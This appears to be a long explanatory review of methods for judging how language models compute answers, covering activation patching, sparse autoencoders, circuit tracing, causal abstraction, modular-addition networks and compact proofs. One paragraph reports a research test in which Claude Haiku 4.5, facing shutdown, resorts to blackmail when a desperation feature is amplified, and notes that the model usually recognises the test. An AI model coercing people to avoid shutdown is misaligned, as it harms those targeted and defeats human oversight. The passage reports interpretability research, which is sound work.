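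3. In the patched run, it reads "The Colosseum is in" again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the saved one from the clean run.

If the patched model becomes more likely to answer "Paris", the component carries something that distinguishes the two landmarks. Everything the prompts share, such as the language and the type of question, stays fixed. To find where the model represents the language, a researcher could instead pair an English prompt about the Colosseum with its Italian translation.

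To measure the result, researchers usually take the score that the model gives to "Paris" and subtract the score it gives to "Rome". They then compare the three runs:

normalised patching effect = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

Suppose that the difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The effect is

(2.5 − (−2)) ÷ (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 ÷ 6 = 0.75

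so this one component restores three quarters of the model's preference for "Paris". An effect of 1 would mean full restoration, and 0 would mean that the patch did nothing.

A component can matter even if patching it has no effect. If the model needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone in the corrupted run does nothing, because B is still wrong. Researchers can find A by copying its corrupted activation into the clean run, which makes the right answer disappear. If either A or B is enough, restoring one of them brings the answer back, but corrupting one does no harm because the other still works. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run therefore tests whether a component is sufficient, and patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

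The either-or case occurs in practice. When researchers ablate certain attention heads, "backup" heads that are normally inactive perform part of the same function, which makes the ablated heads look less important than they are.

Researchers can also restrict a patch to a single connection, so that it reaches only one later component. This "path patching" can show whether one component affects the output directly or only through another. Like any patching result, the finding holds only for the kind of prompts the researchers used.

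### Behavioural faithfulness

Researchers can test all the components of a circuit together, as Nikankin and colleagues did for arithmetic, by replacing every activation outside it. Mueller and colleagues take the replacements from a contrasting prompt, and measure how much of the model's behaviour survives as

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) ÷ (full model − empty)

where "circuit" is the model's score when only the circuit is intact, "full model" is its normal score, and "empty" is its score when the researchers have replaced every component. If the full model scores 4, the empty one −2 and the circuit 3.4, the faithfulness is 5.4 ÷ 6 = 0.9. This is behavioural faithfulness, because it compares outputs. A circuit could produce the right outputs while the researchers were wrong about what its parts compute.

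Faithfulness can also go above 1. Some components lower the score of the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out may do better than the whole model. With a score of 5.2, the circuit in the example would have a faithfulness of 1.2. That is good for someone who wants to find the parts that help with the task, but bad for someone who wants an accurate description of the model. Mueller and colleagues, who found that researchers had mixed up these two aims, use a separate measure for each. One rewards high faithfulness, and the other penalises any distance from 1.

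A circuit's size also matters, because a circuit that includes the entire network has a faithfulness of exactly 1 but explains nothing. Mueller and colleagues therefore judge a method by the circuits it finds at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a contest using their benchmark did particularly well when they combined several methods and dropped components whose effects were unstable.

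### Sparse autoencoders

All these tests assume that the researcher has already divided the network into sensible parts. Single neurons are often a poor choice because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network can store more features than it has neurons because features share neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to separate the features again. It learns a large dictionary of directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, and rewrites each list of activations a as a sum of a few of them:

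â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i on this input, and is zero for most features, and b is a constant. Training minimises

loss = |a − â|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a sparsity penalty, which increases with each active feature. The number λ sets the balance between them.

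A small example shows how the penalty affects which features an SAE learns. Suppose two neurons have activations (3, 4), and the dictionary contains three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild the activations exactly from the first two directions, with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with strength 5. The penalty is 7λ for the first option and 5λ for the second, so training favours the single direction that runs across both neurons. If (3, 4) is a common pattern, the SAE will tend to give it its own feature. The SAE can have more features than there are neurons, as it does here.

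Researchers then name a feature by looking at the inputs on which it is active. This takes a lot of reading, because a single transcript can produce thousands or millions of feature activations. The June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce the number by averaging activations over a whole reply before training the SAE. In one test, the reply wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The most active features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the top feature of the averaged one concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged that the averaged features described a reply more completely in 77% of cases. But it picked the right reply out of ten only 74% of the time using averaged features, compared with 95% using ordinary ones, so averaging loses detail.

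A low loss shows that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can rebuild a network's activations from a few features at a time, but not that the network itself uses those features or that the researcher has named them correctly. To make a causal claim about a feature, researchers still have to intervene on it.

### Attribution graphs

SAE features describe a model's state at one point, not how one state leads to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) presented Anthropic's method for connecting features into a circuit. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose loss, like an SAE's, combines a reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder learns to predict the outputs of a model's MLPs from their inputs. Its features can therefore replace the MLPs, which produces a "replacement model" with more readable parts.

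For a given prompt, they record which features are active and draw a graph of how each affects the others. The strength of a connection is

effect of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

and the input to each feature is the sum of the connections that lead into it. "Error nodes" stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The researchers then prune the graph, because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, and group similar features by hand.

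Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The model might identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also includes a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

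So far this describes only the replacement model, so the researchers treated it as a hypothesis about Claude and tested it by intervening on Claude itself. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left those for naming a capital largely unaffected. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, at least on this prompt, because a model that relied only on the shortcut would not be expected to change its answer in this way.

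Interventions do not always confirm the details of a proposed mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude the problem 36 + 59 and suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6. Claude answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a second number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but Claude answered 91. The researchers concluded that the last digit has a separate path, but advised readers not to make too much of the exact numbers.

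### Causal abstraction

The claim that a network follows a certain algorithm is stronger than the claim that some of its components matter. It requires that the algorithm's steps correspond to states of the network, and that changing a state has the same effect as changing the corresponding step. Causal abstraction is a theory of when these conditions hold. To apply it, researchers write the algorithm as a small causal model, match each of its variables to a part of the network, and make the same change in both.

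Geiger and colleagues give the example of a task about two pairs of shapes. The right answer is "true" if the shapes match within both pairs or within neither, and "false" otherwise. An obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, "first pair matches" and "second pair matches", then checks whether they are equal. For the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the variables are true and false, so the answer is "false".

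Now take another input, whose first pair is a square and a pentagon. Its first variable is false. If a researcher copies that value into the original calculation, both variables are false and the algorithm's answer changes to "true". The researcher then does the equivalent in the network by copying the activations that supposedly hold "first pair matches" from one run into the other. This is an interchange intervention. It is activation patching with a prediction attached, because the algorithm specifies what the network should now answer. Over many pairs of inputs,

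interchange intervention accuracy = (swaps after which network and algorithm agree) ÷ (all swaps)

If both inputs in every pair were identical, the swaps would change nothing, and the figure would be the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree. A benchmark score is thus a special case of this test. It is weaker because many algorithms can give the right answers, but fewer would also predict how the network responds when someone changes its intermediate steps. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) makes the test stricter by concentrating on pairs for which the swap should change the answer, since a network could pass on the other pairs even if the swap had no effect on it.

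*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes interchange intervention accuracy as a graded measure of faithfulness, so a hypothesis can be 90% right. The accuracy is also an average over a sample, so it has a standard error, like any benchmark score. If the model's output matches the hypothesis's prediction in 450 of 500 independent swaps, the accuracy is 90%, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Even 100% would establish the match only for the kinds of inputs and swaps that the researchers tried.

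### A complete case: addition modulo 113

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is one of the most complete investigations of this kind. The researchers trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock numbered 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 past a full turn.

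There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on all the rest, so its test score had no sampling error. At first the network memorised the training sums and failed on the test sums. It began to solve nearly all the test sums only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network turns addition into rotation. It places each number on a circle, represented by a sine and a cosine. For the numbers a and b, it computes

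cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb), sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113

The frequency k is a whole number that determines how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle. With k = 14, for example, 100 lies 44/113 of the way round and 50 lies 22/113. Adding the two rotations gives 66/113, which is where 37 lies.

A network has no built-in operation for adding angles, but it can get the same result by multiplying and adding sines and cosines. Two identities from school trigonometry give the position of the sum:

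cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The attention heads and the MLP carry out this step. The network then has to turn a position into an answer. It scores each candidate answer c using

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the network can store in its weights, so this readout requires only multiplying by constants and adding. When c is the right answer, the result is 1, the highest value a cosine can take.

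One frequency would barely separate the correct answer, 37, from some wrong ones. With k = 14, the wrong answer 45 lies next to 37 on the circle and scores 0.998, compared with 1 for 37. The network therefore uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With k = 35, 45 is almost opposite 37 and scores −0.99. If all five count equally, the cosines add up to 5 for 37 but only about 1.4 for 45.

The researchers' first evidence was patterns in the network's weights and activations. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeable in the weights that first encode the numbers, and the network made significant use of only five of those later. The weights that turn MLP activations into answers consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The MLP's activity along each of these directions closely followed cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)),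 which explained 93% to 98% of the variance. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a simple formula in a single frequency.

Such regularity is unlikely to be an accident, but it is still a correlation, so the researchers replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss. The loss is zero when the network assigns a probability of 1 to every right answer, and about 4.7 when it assigns equal probability to all 113 candidates.

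| Change to the network | Loss on the test sums |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activity | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not hurt performance. Together these results are strong evidence for the account, because the parts it describes are enough for near-perfect performance, and the network does worse than guessing without the ten directions. The formulas leave 79 neurons undescribed and fit the others only approximately, but deleting what the account leaves out slightly improves the network's performance, so the remainder seems to be mostly noise.

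The account also let Nanda and colleagues detect learning that the test scores had hidden. They removed the five frequencies from the network at earlier stages of training. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, this made little difference, because the network was relying on memory. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes it did more and more damage, so the network was steadily coming to depend on the rotation method. Its performance on the test sums stayed poor throughout this period, which on its own would have suggested that it was learning nothing general. The jump in performance came later, when training cleared away the memorised answers. However, the researchers knew which frequencies to remove only because they had studied the finished network, and they say they could not have predicted when the jump would happen.

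They found broadly the same method in other small transformers with different depths, moduli and random starting weights. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to other mathematical operations, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a network that generates images of the answers. However, other researchers have found similar networks that add modulo a number in a different way.

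### Large language models

Traces of the rotation method appear in language models too. Ameisen and colleagues discuss work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found parts of a model's activations that track a number's size and its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they kept only those parts, the model could still do much of its arithmetic. But some important features in Anthropic's analysis, such as one for answers that begin with 95, don't fit a description in sines and cosines. Addition is among the simplest things that large models do, yet nobody has explained it in one of them as completely as in the small transformer.

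For language in general, circuit tracing gives satisfying insight on only the quarter or so of prompts mentioned earlier, and even the successful cases, according to Lindsey and colleagues, capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. No single number gives the share of a model's computation that researchers can explain, but Ameisen and colleagues report several that bear on it:

- The best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had excluded prompts on which the model was wrong or very confident, so the test was harder than ordinary text.
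- In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active on each token.
- In an example graph for the 18-layer model, features supplied 80% of the input to the nodes that mattered most, and error nodes supplied the rest. Only 61% of the influence on the output could be followed all the way back to the prompt without meeting an error node.
- Pruning makes a graph about ten times smaller, at the cost of roughly another 20% of the behaviour it explains.

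How much a graph reveals also depends on the kind of prompt. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why an attention head attended to particular tokens. For example, Claude correctly chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to features that mark B as the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

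Other groups have been able to check the method, partly because Anthropic released its tools for use on open-weight models in May 2025. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath present replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies the method to GPT-2 Small, an old model. Other researchers had already partly worked out how it completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The tools found features that promote later years, as expected, but some of these promoted the same years whatever the starting date, unlike the neurons in the earlier account. The Goodfire researchers took the result as support for the method, but also as a hint that it may divide up a computation differently from the way analysing neurons does.

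Anthropic makes narrower claims in some of its work on newer models. The May 2026 *Circuits Updates* describe a test of Claude Haiku 4.5 in a scenario where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. The model normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. The researchers amplified several similar-looking features related to desperation, and one made the model resort to blackmail while the others had no effect. This establishes that the feature can cause the behaviour when artificially amplified, but not that it would do so in ordinary use. Anthropic asks readers to treat such results as preliminary.

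## Can models with the same score work in different ways?

Two models can give the same answers to every question on a test but compute them differently. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the same inputs and outputs are compatible with more than one mechanism. An evaluator also needs to know whether two such models would still agree on questions outside the test.

### Block's lookup table

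The best-known version of the argument comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block argued against the idea, associated with the Turing test, that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart.

Block describes a machine that can hold a typed conversation with a judge for an hour. A large team of programmers first writes down every possible conversation of that length in which one side's replies make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, it picks a conversation that begins with all three sentences so far and prints the fourth. The replies are always sensible, but Block thinks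 the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

Block accepts that Martians who talked as we do could be intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours. His argument only requires one example of a process that clearly isn't intelligent, and he thinks looking up answers is one.

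McDermott disagrees in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). If scientists had a computer model of a mind, software could in principle convert it into an equivalent table without anyone inventing the replies. He sees no reason to call the model intelligent but not the table. This dispute is largely about what counts as intelligence, which an evaluator doesn't have to settle. A more practical objection is that nobody could build the table.

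Block roughly estimates that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long such a table could last. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries 5 bits of information, which makes about 16.7 bits a second. The number of possible conversations doubles with every bit, so

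longest conversation in seconds = log₂(storage in bits) ÷ 16.7

Each extra second multiplies the storage needed by about 100,000. A spherical machine with a radius of one mile, holding a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre, would run out of space in less than six seconds. Even at an impossibly high storage density, the limit is about 27 seconds, because signals would take too long to cross a larger machine.

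Behaviour is therefore some evidence about mechanism if we know how big the system is. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes critics of a similar thought experiment who argued that a compact program could pass the test only if it represented abstract concepts and could learn and reason. Otherwise, they argued, it would be hard to explain how such a small program could produce so much behaviour.

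This argument is much weaker for benchmarks, because a table with 500 rows could hold every answer to a test of 500 fixed questions. A table of every sum of two numbers below 1,000 would have a million rows, far fewer than the eight billion weights of the model that Nikankin and colleagues studied. There are nearly 10³⁰ ways to choose the three ten-digit numbers in Wen and colleagues' problems, so no model could store all of those answers, but a model could still use the school method, a collection of narrow rules or something else. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that interpretability research has made it increasingly hard to see language models as lookup tables, but this doesn't show which other method a particular model uses.

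### The Clock and the Pizza

Small networks are good for studying this question because researchers can test them on every possible input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59, a smaller version of the task that Nanda and colleagues had analysed. They compared two networks in detail, both with perfect accuracy. One was a standard transformer, and the other had its attention fixed to give both numbers the same weight.

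Both networks placed the numbers on circles. According to Zhong and colleagues, the standard network then added the two numbers' angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described, while the other network used the midpoint between the numbers' positions. Zhong and colleagues called the first method the Clock and the second the Pizza.

A 12-hour clock face shows how the Pizza method works. The pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4 (16 is 4 past a full turn). The midpoints of all three pairs lie on the line from 2 to 8. Every possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by computing which line the midpoint is on.

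The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The pair 5 and 11 also adds up to 4, but its midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. The scores for a candidate answer c therefore differ between the two methods:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is 2πk/59, where k is the frequency of the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza score is 1 when a and b are equal, and approaches 0 as they move to opposite sides of the circle. The network still gets every sum right because it uses several circles with different spacings, and numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

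Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the methods apart:

| Measurement | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient symmetricity | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |

Gradient symmetricity compares the effect on a score of slightly moving the first number's position with the effect of slightly moving the second's. The two effects match in the Pizza method, because either move shifts the midpoint by the same amount. They generally differ in the Clock method, where the network multiplies the two positions.

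Distance irrelevance concerns the scores that a network gives to correct answers:

distance irrelevance = (average spread of scores among pairs the same distance apart) ÷ (spread of scores among all pairs)

A value near 0 means the distance between the two numbers explains most of the variation, as the Pizza formula predicts. The researchers also reduced each network's input to a single circle. The Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong when the two numbers were certain distances apart. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on distance.

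The gradient test requires white-box access, but anyone who can see a network's score for each candidate answer can calculate distance irrelevance without knowing its weights. The two networks were equally accurate but behaved slightly differently, and a benchmark that records only right and wrong answers would miss the difference.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

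### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock, the Pizza and the methods of some simpler networks are all versions of one abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. This matters because if tiny networks can learn unrelated methods from the same sums, an explanation of one model may be of little use for the next.

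The theorem shows how to identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, because no other number in that range is on both lists.

A prime number such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors like this, so the networks use a looser method. The neurons for each frequency narrow the answer to a group of numbers close together on that frequency's circle, and the right answer is the number that best fits all the groups. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently.

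*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from largely the same team, goes further and concludes that networks do not learn the Clock in practice, although it is possible in theory. The team downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and studied all the neurons for one frequency together. In both networks, two directions explained more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the sums formed a disc, as the Pizza method predicts. A network that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together did work differently. It used four directions, and its sums formed a doughnut-shaped surface.

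If this is right, the Clock account is wrong about where the multiplication happens, because even a standard transformer adds the two positions before its neurons act on them. Nanda and colleagues' evidence that their network depends on five frequencies would still hold. The two networks would still not be identical, since Zhong and colleagues measured large differences in how they respond to small changes in their inputs. Whether they use one algorithm or two seems to depend on how detailed the description is. Their answers are the same either way, because both networks get all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums right.

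### Shortcut learning

For most tasks, testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and models that work differently can give different answers on the rest. An example is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether one implies or contradicts the other. Lee and colleagues describe 2018 research that found models could predict the right label in popular datasets from only one of the two sentences. One sentence isn't enough to do the task properly, so the wording must have given clues to the label. If the people who wrote the contradictions had often used "nobody", for example, a model could guess "contradiction" whenever it saw that word.

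The one-sentence result shows that a model could score well by using a shortcut, but a model that saw both sentences might not have relied on that shortcut. Researchers therefore built tests on which shortcuts would fail. Such a test could pair "The doctor paid the actor" with "The actor paid the doctor". The sentences contain the same words, but neither implies the other. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which language inference models did badly on tests that depended on sentence structure or on the meanings of particular words.

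Researchers made these discoveries through behavioural tests, in which they hid or changed part of the input and checked the score, without having to look inside the models. Others then reduced the problem by removing examples that a shortcut could solve, collecting harder ones or changing how they trained the models. Lee and colleagues object that people found the shortcuts by trial and error and had to design new test items to do so. They hope interpretability will find shortcuts that nobody has thought to test for, but for language inference they present this mainly as a goal.

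*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) discusses a similar case in GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. On stories that test whether a reader understands that someone else has a false belief, GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children. Language models did much worse when another researcher made small changes to the stories that kept the required inference the same. Millière and Buckner conclude that a test's construct validity, meaning whether it measures what it is meant to measure, depends partly on how the test-taker produces its answers. Psychologists have other reasons to think that children can reason about beliefs, so a good score is evidence that a child has done so. A language model might get the same score by combining patterns from its training text. They add that a model may also fail a test for reasons that have little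 to do with the ability in question.

A more recent example is Wen and colleagues' 2026 hypothesis about how Qwen3-4B carries digits, which predicts mistakes mainly when the carry potential is close to a whole number. With random digits, the potential for a given column is within 0.02 of a whole number only about 4% of the time, so an ordinary test would contain few of the hardest cases. Testers could use the hypothesis to write a test made up entirely of such cases. If the hypothesis is right, Qwen would score lower on that test than on an ordinary one, while a program that carried exactly would score the same on both.

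### Compact proofs

Understanding how a model works can also help to prove something about its behavior on all possible inputs at once. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers they had trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, and the transformers got 99.92% of them right on average.

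The most direct way to prove this is to run a network on all 17 million inputs. This treats the network as a black box and soon becomes impractical as the inputs get longer. Inputs of ten numbers instead of four would have about 10¹⁸ possibilities.

The researchers first worked out the mechanism in order to shorten the proof. Each network has one attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by one. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from the four positions.

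Suppose the input is (12, 5, 40, 9). If the network picks 40 from (12, 12, 40, 9), (5, 5, 40, 9) and the other similarly simplified versions, it must also pick 40 from the original input. The proof therefore only has to cover inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. This reduces the number of cases from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³, and the proof can reuse many intermediate results.

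An even shorter proof relies on the fact that the head gives little weight to numbers well below the largest. The proof assumes the worst case for all of these numbers together instead of checking each one. For anything else that the account leaves unexplained, it also assumes the values that would harm the network's performance most. The result is a lower bound, so the network's true accuracy is at least that high.

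| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average lower bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check simplified inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third needs 16 times less computation than the second but guarantees only 70.2% accuracy, although the networks' actual accuracy is unchanged. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and some of the short ones guaranteed almost no accuracy.

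The guarantee also depends on how well the explanation fits the network. Some of the proofs assume that the head's attention depends only on the size of each number, and these proofs gave better bounds for networks where that was closer to true. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to judge how accurate and simple any mechanistic explanation is, and lists later work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues that uses the method.

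The short proofs are less impressive as a measure of accuracy. A random sample of 10,000 inputs would usually estimate the accuracy of one of these networks to within about 0.06 percentage points. A proof offers certainty that a sample cannot, but a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy still allows almost 800,000 wrong answers and doesn't identify the inputs that produce them, so it is little help with rare failures.

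Larger models will probably be harder to prove things about. Small errors in a network's parts often do not accumulate, but unless researchers can explain why, a proof has to allow for the worst combination of them. In one of Gross and colleagues' attempts, the proof had to allow for an error orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee worthless. Their networks had only one layer and no MLPs, so it is unclear whether the method can work for anything like a modern language model.

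### Predicting untested inputs

*Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a multiplication table up to 12 × 12 cannot give the answer to 13 × 12. On a test that covers only the 144 problems in the table, someone who reads off the answers will get the same score as someone who can multiply. To predict whether a test-taker can solve 13 × 12, we need to know how they got their answers.

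Knowing a model's mechanism adds information to its score when it helps researchers predict what the model will do on untested inputs. For example, researchers can use Wen and colleagues' account of carrying to predict which of the 10³⁰ possible problems Qwen is likely to get wrong. Knowing whether a model uses the Clock or the Pizza adds nothing about the 3,481 sums, because researchers already know all its answers.

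Mechanistic explanations can also fit every input tested and still be wrong. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish, where it has to choose a masculine or feminine form. Researchers find a neuron that is active whenever the text mentions a doctor and makes the model choose the masculine. This looks like a bias about the profession, but if every doctor in the researchers' examples was a man, and every man was a doctor, the neuron might represent "male" instead. To find out, the researchers would have to test the model on sentences about a woman who is a doctor or a man who is a nurse, where the two explanations predict different results.

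## How far can mechanistic claims be trusted?

Lee and colleagues use the invented example of a neuron that might represent either "doctor" or "male" to argue that, if researchers want to evaluate models by their mechanisms, claims about those mechanisms must meet the same standards as other scientific claims. They name three standards. A claim is falsifiable if some test or intervention could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism again in repeated runs and on unfamiliar inputs. It is predictive if it leads to new expectations about the model's behaviour that researchers can check.

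They judge four families of methods by these standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model must base its predictions on concepts that experts chose in advance, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray. "Attention" means explaining a model's behavior by the words its attention heads attend to. None of the four meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) get a "No" partly because a feature for refusing requests, which researchers found using chat text, failed to carry over when the same model read ordinary web text.

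These verdicts are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. The table also leaves out activation patching, circuits and causal abstraction, which support most of the stronger claims about mechanisms. Other researchers have tested those methods by looking for cases where they give convincing but wrong answers.

### Dormant pathways

Claims tested with activation patching are falsifiable, since a patch may fail to change the model's answer. But a patch can also change the answer for reasons unrelated to the claimed mechanism. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this happens when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component.

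Suppose a component has just two activations. The first is 1 when the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower and −1 when it is about the Colosseum, but no later part of the network uses it. Raising the second would make the model more likely to answer "Paris", but it is 0 for both prompts. The component therefore has no effect on whether the model answers "Paris" or "Rome", and copying both activations from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum run leaves the answer unchanged.

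Now suppose that the researcher patches only along a direction v that runs diagonally between the two activations. The rule is

patched activations = Colosseum activations + (p − q)v

where p and q measure how far the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum activations extend along v. With v = (1, 1)/√2, p is 1/√2 and q is −1/√2, so the patch adds (1, 1) to (−1, 0) and produces (0, 1). The second activation has risen from 0 to 1, and the model leans towards "Paris". The researcher might conclude that v is where the model stores a landmark's location, although neither prompt normally activates the pathway that changed the answer. Makelov and colleagues call it a dormant pathway.

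Researchers are likely to find such directions if they search for any direction that changes the answer when patched. Makelov and colleagues ran such a search on the task about who gave what to whom and found a direction that seemed to store the positions of the names. It was in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing. The layer may store this information, with a second direction normally canceling it out. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because a similar direction would then exist in almost every MLP layer between two communicating parts of the network.

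In a different part of the network, the same search found a direction for the names' positions that did hold up under further experiments. In the two-activation example, removing the part of v that nothing later in the network uses exposes the illusion, because the patch then stops working. Circuit tracing should be less prone to this problem because it does not find its features by searching for directions that change the answer.

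The finding also applies to methods that change a stored fact by slightly adjusting one layer's weights. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer contained the fact. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the fact was stored in that layer.

### Several explanations for one network

Even when a patch works for the right reason, more than one account of the mechanism may predict the result. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the possible accounts of a network small enough that they could check every circuit in it. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

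Several combinations of simpler steps can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and then rules out the case where both are. Another checks for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accepts either. An explanation of the network should show which steps the network uses and where.

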